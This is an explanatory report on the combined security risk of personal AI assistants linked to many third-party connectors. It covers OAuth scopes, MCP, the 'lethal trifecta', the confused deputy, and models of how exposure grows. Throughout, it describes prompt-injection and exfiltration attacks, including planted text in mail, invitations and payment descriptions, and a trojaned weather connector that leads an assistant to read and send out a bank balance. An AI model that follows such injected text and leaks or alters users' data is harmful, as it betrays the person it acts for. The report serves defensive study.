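# Combined risk in personal AI assistants with many third-party connectors

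## What does a personal assistant with many connectors have access to?

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that acts for one person across their accounts and devices. It may read mail, keep a calendar, sort files, answer messages and pay for shopping. It does this through connectors, which are links that let the assistant read from an outside service or act in it. Companies also call them apps, plugins or extensions. Some connectors come from the assistant's maker or the connected service, and others come from developers the user has never heard of.

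Users approve connectors one at a time. Each approval is a grant, which is a permission that the user gives to one app, connector or assistant. The approval screens for a calendar and a bank each cover only that one connector, but the assistant can use both within the same minute. The aggregate grant is everything the assistant can see and do through all its grants together. Combined risk is the risk that arises from the aggregate grant rather than from any single connector.

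In 2026 this became an issue for consumers. Chatbots answer questions and retrieve information. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that technology companies now promote agents as the next step. In theory, an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, whereas a chatbot would only help with the wording.

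### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a calendar and a restaurant-booking service, and types "summarise my meetings and book a table". The assistant's software gives that request to a language model, along with other text. The model's context is everything it has to work from when it decides what to do. At the start, the context holds the maker's instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is one operation that a connector offers, such as "list events" or "make reservation". Its description is a short text, usually written by the connector's developer, on what the tool does and what details it needs.

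The model can reach the calendar only through a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the details it needs, here "list events" and today's date. The software passes the call to the connector, which queries the calendar service and gets back the day's entries. These go into the context too, with their titles, times, guests and any notes the organisers wrote. The model can then write the summary. The entries also show a free evening from seven o'clock, so the model produces a second call, to the booking service, with a time, a name and a party size. The confirmation comes back into the context, and the model reports to the user.

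The calendar company and the booking company are not linked, but data from both enters the model's context. The model has the whole day's calendar available when it writes the booking request, and the request's contents depend largely on what the model judges relevant. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app that ChatGPT uses may receive relevant parts of the conversation, relevant stored memories if the user has memory switched on, and technical details such as an approximate location. The app's provider then handles this data under its own privacy policy.

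Many assistants handle this traffic through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI models to tools. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes its three parts. The host is the application the user sees, the client is a component inside the host that sends and receives the calls, and the MCP server is the program that offers the tools. An MCP server can be a small piece of code written by one person, and within 16 months there were nearly 60,000 MCP servers. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI also uses MCP in its kit for making ChatGPT apps, which extends the standard with login and payment features, according to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*.

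An assistant can also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that it loads when needed, for instance to prepare an expense report in a certain format. A skill can work without a linked account or sign-in. Its text goes into the model's context, and the model acts on it using the tools the connectors already provide.

### Grants, scopes and access tokens

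A service that holds private data normally requires proof of the user's consent before it gives a connector access. Connectors usually supply that proof through OAuth, an open standard that lets a person give one company's program access to their account at another without sharing their password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists OAuth permissions among the foundations of ChatGPT's apps.

When a user connects a mailbox, the assistant sends them to the mail company's own sign-in page, so the assistant never sees the password. The mail company then shows the permissions the connector has requested. If the user agrees, the company issues an access token, a long string of characters that represents the user, the app and those permissions. The connector includes the token in each later request. Access tokens tend to expire quickly, but many services also issue a longer-lived token that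 the connector can use to get new ones, so access can last for months without the user being asked again. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested permissions before they approve a connection.

The stated limit of a grant is its scope, such as "read mail" or "read and send mail". A single connector can allow many actions. Dropbox's list of features for its own connector says that ChatGPT can view, create, move, copy and delete files, and create links for sharing them. Scopes also grow. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new actions for four existing apps, including write actions where the service supports them, and asked administrators to review the scopes and authorise them again where necessary. A user who reconnects an app after such an update may be allowing it to do more than it could before.

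A scope limits which operations an assistant can perform and which kinds of data it can access, but not the purposes it uses them for. Permission to read mail generally covers the whole mailbox, even if the task needs only one message. The scope also stops applying to data once the service has released it. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a white paper on business connectors, warns that the receiving tool can store, transform or redistribute the data it gets.

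The same paper reports a test from May 2026 in which Microsoft asked its own assistant, Copilot, and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, under various restrictions. None of the four could open a file that the user had no right to open. When a company policy barred Copilot from processing a sensitive file, Copilot did not read it, but the other three did. Microsoft sells Copilot in competition with these products, and testing a policy written to stop Copilot was likely to favour it. Still, the test illustrates how an outside assistant can inherit a user's permissions without the employer's other controls on the data.

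### On demand, copied in advance, or across the whole device

What an assistant holds at a given moment, and what a user can take back, depends on how it reaches the data.

With on-demand access, the connector fetches an item when the model requests it, and the service checks the user's permission at that moment. Disconnecting stops further fetching but does not remove what the assistant has already fetched. OpenAI explains that existing chats, saved files and memories remain until the user deletes them separately. Deleting a chat leaves the app connected. Lowering an app's permission inside ChatGPT neither disconnects the app nor revokes the access already granted at the provider, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The provider may have its own unlinking page, which is worth checking.

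Other connectors copy material in advance and build a searchable index elsewhere. This makes searches faster, but the copy can become outdated. If a file's owner withdraws someone's access, that person's assistant may still find the file until the next synchronisation, a gap that Microsoft calls a "stale permissions window". The ChatGPT indexing that OpenAI documents is a workplace feature that an administrator controls. An employee who disconnects ends only their own connection. Copying can continue for colleagues, and the administrator has to clear the index separately. Restricting an app's live actions does not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT can retrieve from the copy.

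Device-wide access largely bypasses connectors. ChatGPT's desktop application has a built-in browser and can use local files and other programs directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that some personal agents also report phone notifications. These contain fragments of information from every app that sends them, including apps the user never chose to connect. A browser that is logged in to the user's accounts gives even broader access, because no permission scope limits it. The website treats the assistant's actions as the user's, so the assistant can do nearly anything there that the user could do by clicking.

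No service issued a token to the assistant in that situation, so there is none to revoke. The user has to withdraw the permission in the device's settings, sign the browser out of each site and remove any stored passwords. These steps don't delete copies the assistant has already made or recall messages it has already sent.

### Prompt injection

Data ends up in the assistant's context however it arrives, and strangers wrote much of it, including incoming mail, invitations, web pages and product reviews. Prompt injection is text in a message, page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security company Sophos, describes the indirect form, in which an attacker plants the instruction in something the assistant reads on the user's behalf. The assistant carries out the instruction with the user's privileges, and the user never sees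 the attack.

Models are vulnerable to this because of how they process text. A conventional mail program can safely display a message containing an instruction to empty the mailbox, because the program takes commands only from its buttons and menus. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one run of text, with no such separation between commands and content, and works out what should come next. Developers label the source of each part and train models to give the user's words more weight than words inside a tool result. But the software doesn't enforce this priority, so a model can still follow an instruction in a tool result.

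Hou and colleagues cite a documented case in an MCP server for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Log text that the server returned to the model could influence a later tool call. To see how common unsafe flows are, they scanned the code of 15,452 MCP servers and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of them, well under one per cent. The paths ran either from a request into a sensitive operation, or from outside content or private data into the server's output. They assumed that the developers were honest. The count is best read as a minimum, since the scanner had missed two of 32 known cases in a benchmark.

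Outside text can also reach an assistant without a new request from the user. For example, users can subscribe a ChatGPT conversation to new messages from a connected app, such as those in a Slack channel. An assistant that receives outside text, has access to private data and can send information out has what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

### The products of late 2026

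Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, through its own app and WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine, effectively a private computer in the cloud, with its own browser and the user's stored data and login details. Users decide whether Muse can only read their mail or also send it. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything sent from the machine to the internet. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and the payment service Link can supply a one-time card number for each purchase.

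These measures protect passwords and card numbers, but they do not reduce what Muse can read after it has signed in. SiliconANGLE observed that Meta is asking for far more information than Facebook and Instagram can see, and Social Media Today reported that Muse also connects to a user's profiles on those two networks. Users can disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to forget particular things. Meta does not say in its announcement whether disconnecting a service also removes what Muse has learned from it.

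OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). On 2 December the company extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples: a dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do either, it needs continuing access to bills or purchases before the user asks about them.

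Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, groups dots with Muse, Grok Bots and OpenClaw as agents that retain context and keep working over time. OpenClaw combines chat, connected services and reusable skills, and it can run on a local machine, so its access can include the user's own computer. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also use connectors in ordinary conversations, without a persistent agent. Microsoft's test, for instance, covered a Claude connector to SharePoint and a Claude add-in that works on open Excel files.

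A dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of its launch announcement. *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK* listed seven third-party apps when they first opened inside ChatGPT in October 2025, including Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow, with OpenTable and others due within weeks. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but the number of apps has clearly grown. Meta's announcement has no connector count for Muse, and comparable totals for Claude, Grok Bot and OpenClaw are hard to establish. For any assistant that accepts MCP servers from outside an official directory, the upper limit is closer to 60,000, the number of servers in existence.

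No maker appears to have published how many connectors a typical user has. Someone with a catalogue of 4,000 apps might connect two or forty, so the total access a typical user grants is unknown. Some people limit that access on purpose. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz would welcome the help but does not trust Muse or dots with email, bank details or health records. Kovetz says someone else could take advantage of the agents, or the agents could go beyond their users' instructions.

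## Why is the combined risk more than the sum of the separate risks?

To send a user's appointments to someone else, an assistant must be able to both read the calendar and send messages. If one connector only reads the calendar and another only sends messages, the risk exists only when the assistant has both. Adding up separate ratings for each connector misses this risk, so the total is too low. The size of the gap depends on which connectors the user already has.

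### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal a user's data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- an outward channel, meaning any way of communicating externally that could carry data out.

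To steal data this way, an attacker needs untrusted content that carries an instruction to the model, private data worth taking, and an outward channel through which to receive it. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. Outward channels are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can request a web address, load an image or give the user a link to click, so an assistant without permission to send mail may still have one.

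An injected instruction can also do harm without sending any data to the attacker, for example by making the assistant delete files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers that builds partly on Willison's idea, therefore widens the definition of an outward channel to include any ability to "change state", such as making a reservation. A connector that can only place orders would also count.

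Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. A company can do that when it knows its product's channels, but a user who combines connectors from several developers creates a set that none of those developers has examined. Willison concluded that vendors cannot protect such users. That still applies to a person who adds MCP servers to an agent on their own laptop, but it now looks too strong for agents that run entirely on their maker's computers. Meta's Sentinel, for instance, checks whatever leaves Muse's machine, whichever connectors the user chose.

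The trifecta is one case of a more general result. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In the smallest example, a forbidden outcome *f* requires two capabilities, *u* and *v*. An agent with only one of them cannot reach *f*, but an agent with both can. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known this pattern for decades. Because of it, checking every component separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe, however careful the checks are. Spera has a provisional patent on a method for checking combinations, and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the example is short enough for readers to verify themselves.

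Checking connectors in pairs would not be enough either. If three connectors each supply a different one of Willison's three conditions, every pair lacks one condition and would pass the check. A user with 30 connectors has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

### The confused deputy

Willison's conditions describe what an attacker needs. An older idea from computer security explains why an assistant would use its access on a stranger's behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

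Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write in the compiler's own directory, so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers using the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

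Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. It needed the company's authority for the statistics and should have used only the customer's for the debugging output. A deputy here is a program that acts for someone else. It is confused when it uses one party's authority to carry out another's request.

Hardy also asked when the compiler's code had become wrong. It was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission for the statistics file. Similarly, a new grant can make an old connector dangerous even though nobody has changed the old connector's code or scope, so last year's security review may no longer hold.

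Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding rules. Each rule that let programs open more files created new security holes, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. Hardy came to favour "capabilities", references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that capability, rather than the company's authority, to write the file.

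This remedy is hard to apply to a language model. A programmer can make a conventional deputy track whose authority it is using, but a language model does not reliably separate the user's request from a stranger's message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to plan for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools, which for a personal assistant means the aggregate grant.

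That is a sensible basis for planning but a poor forecast, because a model follows an injected instruction only some of the time, whereas the compiler always did what its code required. Even when the model follows the instruction, software outside it can block the action. Researchers are still studying how far such outside limits can go. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which also compares chains of tools to Hardy's compiler, proposes rules for which tools may work together. It leaves open the problem of fully proving that secure parts stay secure when combined.

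### Five ordinary connectors

The table below lists five connectors that a person might have and the conditions each supplies. This assumes that the mail, calendar and chat connectors can write as well as read.

| Connector | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Yes | Yes: anyone can write to the user | Yes |
| Calendar | Yes | Yes: invitations from outsiders | Yes, if it can invite guests |
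| Bank, read-only | Yes | Some: payment descriptions | No |
| Shop | Yes: addresses and past orders | Yes: listings and reviews | Limited: orders and messages to sellers |
| Work chat | Yes | Some: mostly colleagues, sometimes guests | Yes, to anyone who can read the channel |

ChatGPT gained a bank link in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the link can read balances, transactions and debts but cannot move money, and OpenAI says it also cannot pay bills or change account settings. These limits protect the money in the account, but another connector could still send out a list of transactions that the bank link has placed in the context.

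A read-only link can also expose the assistant to hostile text. The sender of a payment writes its description, and the assistant reads it along with the amount. Blue41, a security company, demonstrated the problem on a European bank's own AI assistant with a €0.02 transfer. The customer only had to ask a routine question about recent transactions. The test did not involve ChatGPT, but any assistant that reads payment descriptions is also reading text written by senders.

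For shops, the nearest documented case is OpenAI's description of an apartment listing with hidden instructions that lead an assistant to recommend it whatever the user's criteria were. Sellers write their product listings too, so shops probably have the same weakness. Calendars are better documented. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) includes calendar events with emails and shared documents among the places where outsiders can plant instructions.

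A mail connector can expose a user to the full trifecta by itself, because strangers can write to the user, the mailbox is full of private correspondence, and the assistant can send replies. Meta uses a mail assistant as the main example in its guide for this reason. Willison describes a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that also met all three conditions because it could read comments from the public, open private projects and publish the results. The trifecta therefore does not always require a second connector.

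Adding a connector can increase the combined risk by giving hostile text another way in and by putting more data within reach. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects email, customer support, two project trackers and a data warehouse. An instruction planted in any one of these systems could be used to take data from all of them, so a stranger who can only file a support ticket might obtain sales records. OpenAI gives a household example, in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight email and it ends up sharing bank statements. Mail access would be enough if the user keeps statements in their mailbox, but a bank connector puts the transactions within reach even if the user has never saved a statement.

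### How exposure grows with each connector

A simple model illustrates how quickly the combined risk grows, though its numbers are not measurements. Suppose a user has *n* connectors, each of which can let in hostile text and holds data worth one unit. An attack through any connector succeeds with the same small probability *p*.

If an assistant has *n* isolated connectors, each with probability *p* of being successfully attacked, an attack through one connector reaches only that connector's own store. Counting each store as one unit, the expected loss is *np*. If every connector gives access to every store, each successful attack causes a loss of *n* units, and the expected loss is *n*²*p*. For 30 connectors, the expected loss is 30*p* if they are isolated and 900*p* if they are joined.

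Each new connector also adds more risk than the one before. The first adds one path from an entrance to a store, while the thirtieth adds 59, because its entrance leads to all 30 stores and the 29 older entrances now lead to its store. The user may see much the same approval screen for both connectors.

Real assistants depart from this model in several ways, most of which lower the total.

The formula counts the same data again each time someone steals it, so its growth with the square of *n* is a good approximation only when attacks rarely succeed. If *p* is one per cent, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 entrances fails, and the expected loss is 7.8 units, fairly close to the formula's 9. With isolated connectors, the expected loss would be 0.3 units. If *p* is ten per cent, the formula gives 90 units, but the stores hold only 30 in total, and the correct expected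 loss is 28.7.

The stores also differ greatly in value. Many services send password-reset links by email, so a mailbox can open other accounts and may be worth more than everything else together. Suppose it is worth 100 units and each other store is worth one. Mail alone then carries 100 units of exposure, and mail with one other connector carries 202. Of the 102 units added, 100 come from giving an attacker a second way to reach the mailbox, and only two come from the new connector's own data. For someone with a valuable mailbox, the important question about a shopping or chat connector may be who can write to it.

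Connectors also differ in how easily an attacker can send text through them. Anyone can send an email, a payment description costs the attacker at least a cent, and some connectors accept no outside text. More generally, exposure is the number of entrances (connectors that accept outside text) multiplied by the number of stores. If only five of the 30 connectors are entrances, exposure falls from 900 units (30 × 30) to 150 (5 × 30).

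The model also assumes that every entrance reaches every store, but safeguards can prevent this. An assistant might have to ask before sending anything, or might keep some connectors apart. Splitting them into three sealed groups of ten would reduce the total from 900 units to 300. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface", everything it can access, do or contact, from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible after controls have taken effect. The 900 units measure the reachable surface. The blast radius may be much smaller, though OpenAI warns that requiring approval before sending does not undo the reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

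The formula also treats entrances as independent, although the same language model reads the text from all of them. A trick that works through email will often work through chat, so bad outcomes would tend to occur together. The formula leaves out any extra value that data gain when combined, which would raise the loss above the calculated total.

### How soon the three conditions come together

The model above estimates how much an attack could reach, assuming one is possible. A second illustration concerns whether a set of connectors meets all three of Willison's conditions. Suppose a randomly chosen connector has a 0.6 chance of giving access to private data, a 0.4 chance of taking in untrusted content and a 0.3 chance of offering an outward channel, each independent of the others.

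With one connector, all three conditions are present in 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 of cases, or about 7 per cent. With *n* connectors, each condition is missing only if every connector lacks it. The chance of a complete set is therefore

(1 − 0.4ⁿ) × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

This gives 27 per cent for two connectors, 48 per cent for three, 76 per cent for five and 97 per cent for ten. Beyond ten, the figure can rise by at most three percentage points.

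The chance that at least one connector supplies all three conditions by itself is 20 per cent with three connectors and 53 per cent with ten. The chance that three connectors supply all three conditions as a group is 48 per cent. The difference between 20 and 48 per cent comes entirely from sets in which the connectors meet the conditions together but none meets them all alone. A reviewer who looked at one connector at a time would miss all of these sets.

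The percentages depend heavily on the starting chances. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a census of 1,360 MCP servers, found tools of the three kinds in only 11, 9 and 7 per cent of servers. At those rates, ten servers chosen at random would include all three kinds about one time in five. Many MCP servers do specialised work that involves neither personal data nor the outside world. The connectors that people want for a personal assistant, such as mail and chat, are much more likely to have each kind of tool.

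Connectors also tend to supply the conditions together, contrary to the assumption of independence. Suppose the chance that a connector supplies each condition stays the same, but every connector with an outward channel also has private data and untrusted content, as mail does. The chance of having all three conditions is then 30 per cent with one connector, 66 per cent with three and still 97 per cent with ten. Real users don't choose connectors at random either, and for someone who connects a mailbox first, the chance is 100 per cent from the first connector.

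Exposure continues to grow as users add connectors, even after the chance of having every capability an attack needs has levelled off. The eleventh connector seldom makes an impossible attack possible, but it can still add another way in for an attacker and another store of data.

### The figures of 9, 52 and 92 per cent

A similar curve has circulated widely as a finding about real systems. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef classed 9 per cent of single MCP servers, 52 per cent of combinations of three and 92 per cent of combinations of ten as "high-risk". Yosef co-founded Pynt, which sells security products for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Pynt (2025) used the results in a July press release to promote a product that finds risky combinations.

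Yosef checked each server for a sensitive capability, such as access to files, and for untrusted input, such as emails or scraped web pages. He classed servers with both as high-risk. According to the release, 72 per cent of the 281 servers had a sensitive capability, 13 per cent had untrusted input and 9 per cent had both. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Yosef did not disclose how he extended his findings from single servers to combinations of servers.

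Pynt must have counted combinations in which one server supplies the untrusted input and another the sensitive capability, as well as servers that are faulty on their own. If the risk came only from each server having an independent 9 per cent chance of being faulty, it would be 25 per cent for three servers and 61 per cent for ten, well below the published figures. Including these combinations is reasonable, since they are the reason for studying servers together.

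The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers have both traits between them is 1 − *a*ⁿ − *b*ⁿ + *c*ⁿ, where *a* is the share of servers without untrusted input, *b* the share without a sensitive capability and *c* the share with neither. The result depends on whether the 9 per cent of servers with both traits are also counted in the 72 per cent with a sensitive capability and the 13 per cent with untrusted input. In the ordinary reading of the release, they are. In the alternative reading, the 72 per cent have only a sensitive capability and the 13 per cent have only untrusted input.

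| Number of servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 9% | 36% | 52% | 71% | 92% |
| Independent faults at 9% | 9% | 17% | 25% | 38% | 61% |
| Both traits, overlapping shares | 9% | 22% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Both traits, separate groups | 9% | 36% | 52% | 71% | 92% |

Treating the groups of servers as separate reproduces all five published figures. The first would match anyway, but the other four would not, so Pynt very probably calculated them this way. However, this assumption contradicts the release's description of the servers. If the description is correct, the figures for three and ten servers should be 33 and 75 per cent. If the groups are separate, 81 per cent of the servers have a sensitive capability and 22 per cent accept untrusted input, both higher than the release states. Only Pynt's underlying data would show whether the description or the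 calculation is wrong.

Even the corrected figures would describe only the make-up of server combinations, not how often attackers succeed. Yosef's research page labels the percentages "high-risk", which fits the definition. But the press release calls the same 9 per cent an "exploitation risk", and VentureBeat wrote that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation". A probability of exploitation would have to refer to a period of time, and it would depend on how often attackers send hostile text, how often the model follows it and how often a safeguard or the user stops the action. Pynt's method includes none of these.

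In Pynt's numbers, the risk grows more slowly as more servers are added. The second server adds 27 percentage points, the third adds 16, and the sixth to tenth add about four each. These numbers don't support VentureBeat's claim that the threat "compounds exponentially" with each plugin.

Pynt tested its idea on working systems. In one case, it reports, a connector that took in email was paired with a tool that runs code, and a crafted message led the agent to run code without any action by the user. This is good evidence that such a combination can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In its release, Pynt calls the 9 per cent "fully exploitable with no human approval", but its first recommendation is to switch on the host application's approval prompts, so whether an attack can succeed without approval depends partly on the user's settings.

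The servers and the two traits in Pynt's sample also don't correspond closely to a consumer's mail, bank and shopping accounts. Pynt took the servers from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks, and its sensitive capabilities range from basic file operations to running code. The figures support the claim that combinations often have dangerous ingredients that the separate parts lack, but they don't measure anyone's chance of being attacked.

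### Failures that need more than one tool

Better evidence comes from researchers who looked for specific faults and tested them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers with about 90,000 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. Of these, 8,422 (31 per cent) involved one tool's output or effect making a later tool unsafe.

A scanner's reports can be wrong, so the researchers tested 150 of them by hand in an isolated environment, all from a sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. When they ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps, the harmful effect did not appear. This is direct evidence that the danger lay in the combination, although 19 cases is a small number and the 31 per cent describes the scanner's reports rather than confirmed flaws.

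The study covered chains within single servers, but a personal assistant can also build chains across servers. Zha and colleagues point out that the number of possible tool pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. The servers in their collection had about nine tools each. A user with 30 connectors of that size would have 1,080 pairs of tools within individual connectors and 35,235 pairs that span two connectors. Most of the pairs that span two connectors would be harmless, but scanning each server separately would check none of them.

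The security company Rapid7 also examined MCP servers and reached a similar view. It judged most of them to be low risk individually but found that the risk builds when an agent uses several together. Rapid7, like Pynt, has a commercial interest in the subject, but a vendor trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to invent the finding that most servers are low risk on their own.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications of MCP and four other agent protocols into mathematical models, then used a program to search for sequences of permitted steps that end in an unsafe state. They found 35 problems in the separate specifications. When they modelled the protocols in combination, they found 30 more failures that do not occur in any protocol alone. This method proves that a failure can happen under the model's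 assumptions, but does not estimate how often it will.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an agent that has one server for fetching web pages and another for reading files. The page server is working properly when it returns a page containing hostile text, and the file server is working properly when it opens a file at the agent's request. The system lacks a rule that text from the web must not cause the agent to read a private file and send it out, and none of the five protocols makes anyone responsible for enforcing one.

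## How can data pass from one connected service to another and out?

Data passes from one connector to another through the assistant's context. If the receiving tool sends mail, posts a message or contacts a website, the data leaves the user's accounts. Ordinary tasks move data in the same way, such as when an assistant puts a flight time from an email into a calendar invitation, so the movement alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

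Researchers have described three ways data can leak through connected services. An outsider can plant text that a legitimate connector delivers to the assistant, a connector's developer can be dishonest, or data can go where it should not even though everyone who built the system is honest. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests on researchers' own accounts or invented data. These tests show that a leak is possible, but documented thefts from users are much harder to find.

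### Hostile text through an honest connector

The fullest account of this route is in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, the census of MCP servers mentioned earlier. Zhao and colleagues, who carried it out, divide an attack into three stages:

- Ingestion: the assistant fetches outside content for an ordinary request, and the attacker's text enters the context with it.
- Collection: the model follows that text and uses another tool to read private data, such as files or old messages.
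- Disclosure: the model uses a tool with network access to send the data to an address the attacker controls.

The stages correspond to the three conditions of the lethal trifecta, in the order an attack uses them.

The attacker in this account can only publish text where an assistant may fetch it and wait for data to arrive. They cannot break into the assistant's software, the model or any MCP server, or read or alter the traffic between these components. They don't need to know which files or connectors the victim has. No one else has to be at fault, since every connector can work exactly as its developer intended.

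Here again, connectors that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to two gaps in MCP. The protocol doesn't prevent fetched content from influencing which tool the model uses next, and it doesn't limit a tool to the access that the current task requires.

If the assistant asks before each tool call, the user sees a request to open a file or send a message that has little to do with their question. If it approves tool calls automatically, they see only the answer they asked for. Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics from Anthropic in which about 20 per cent of new users, and over 40 per cent of experienced ones, had switched on full automatic approval.

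### What the census counted

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub. They give two answers for how many of the tools could serve in at least one stage of an attack, 5,666 and 1,062, but these figures measure different things.

A language model labelled each tool based on its description and the inputs it accepts, and three reviewers checked the labels. Based on these labels, 5,666 tools, or 46 per cent, looked capable of fetching outside text, reading private data or sending data out. The researchers then tried to run the tools in a working assistant, using planted test data where they could. They confirmed the capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7 per cent of the collection and about 19 per cent of those that had looked risky. These tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2 per cent.

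The other 4,604 tools are not all harmless. Some did less than their descriptions claimed, and others would not run. About 30 per cent of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers found hard to obtain, for example because the service required a credit card or a company account. Other servers depended on a complicated software environment or failed even when correctly installed. A customer who already has the right account might be able to use a tool that the researchers could not test. So 1,062 is a reasonable minimum and 5,666 a rough upper limit. Services that hold valuable personal data often have strict sign-up rules, so the minimum probably leaves out some of the connectors that matter most to consumers.

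Both numbers reflect tools working as intended. A tool for reading mail, for example, is included because it reads mail. Communication and email servers were the most likely to have a confirmed tool for sending data out, with 20 of 54 offering one. The 370 servers counted include 82 with more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity among programmers.

Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 could serve in only one stage of an attack, and two could serve in all three, so an attacker would nearly always have to combine several tools.

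Zhao and colleagues tested whether such combinations work by building ten chains from widely used tools. Nine chains crossed servers, and one used only mail tools within a Microsoft 365 server. The researchers ran each chain ten times with automatic execution switched on. They emphasise that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but this figure counts a chain that leaked once the same as one that leaked eight times. Overall, 36 of the 100 runs leaked data. The Microsoft 365 chain leaked in three of its ten runs.

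The chain that never worked linked a web crawler, a work planner and a tool for managing record collections. The researchers think the model was unlikely to move naturally between such unrelated tools. If they are right, a personal assistant's mail, calendar and files may be easier to chain than a random set of tools, because people often use them together. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, and two of the seven named models they tested never leaked data. The researchers ran the tests on their own equipment, so the success rates don't measure the risk to a typical user.

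### A dishonest connector

A connector can also be hostile itself, either because its developer made it that way or because someone else has taken control of it. It doesn't need its own access to the user's bank or mailbox, because the text it supplies to the model can influence how the model uses the other connectors.

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) altered a weather connector so that it led Claude's desktop application to read a bank balance through a separate, legitimate connector and send the balance to an outside address. This was a laboratory test on an author's own account.

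The user assumed that a connector can reach only what its own permissions cover. The weather connector never received the bank's access token, so that limit formally held. But the assistant used its own access to the bank on the weather connector's behalf, much as Hardy's compiler used the company's authority for a customer.

The user would see a genuine weather forecast. They would also have had several chances to stop the leak, because the application asked for confirmation before every tool call, including the one that sent the balance out. Croce and South assumed that people would accept these requests as part of a personalised forecast. They did not test how many people would, so their result shows only what happens after approval. They also note that MCP's documentation recommends such requests but does not require them, so another application could omit them. The bank's login expired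 after 30 hours, which would have limited the time an attacker had to use it.

A dishonest connector can steal data from other connectors, and it can also change the data going into or coming out of them. *Les Dissonances* (2025) describes both attacks. In one demonstration, a malicious tool altered the figures from a legitimate stock-market tool before they reached the user. This may be harder to notice than theft, because the answer looks plausible and the user has no reason to doubt the connector they asked for.

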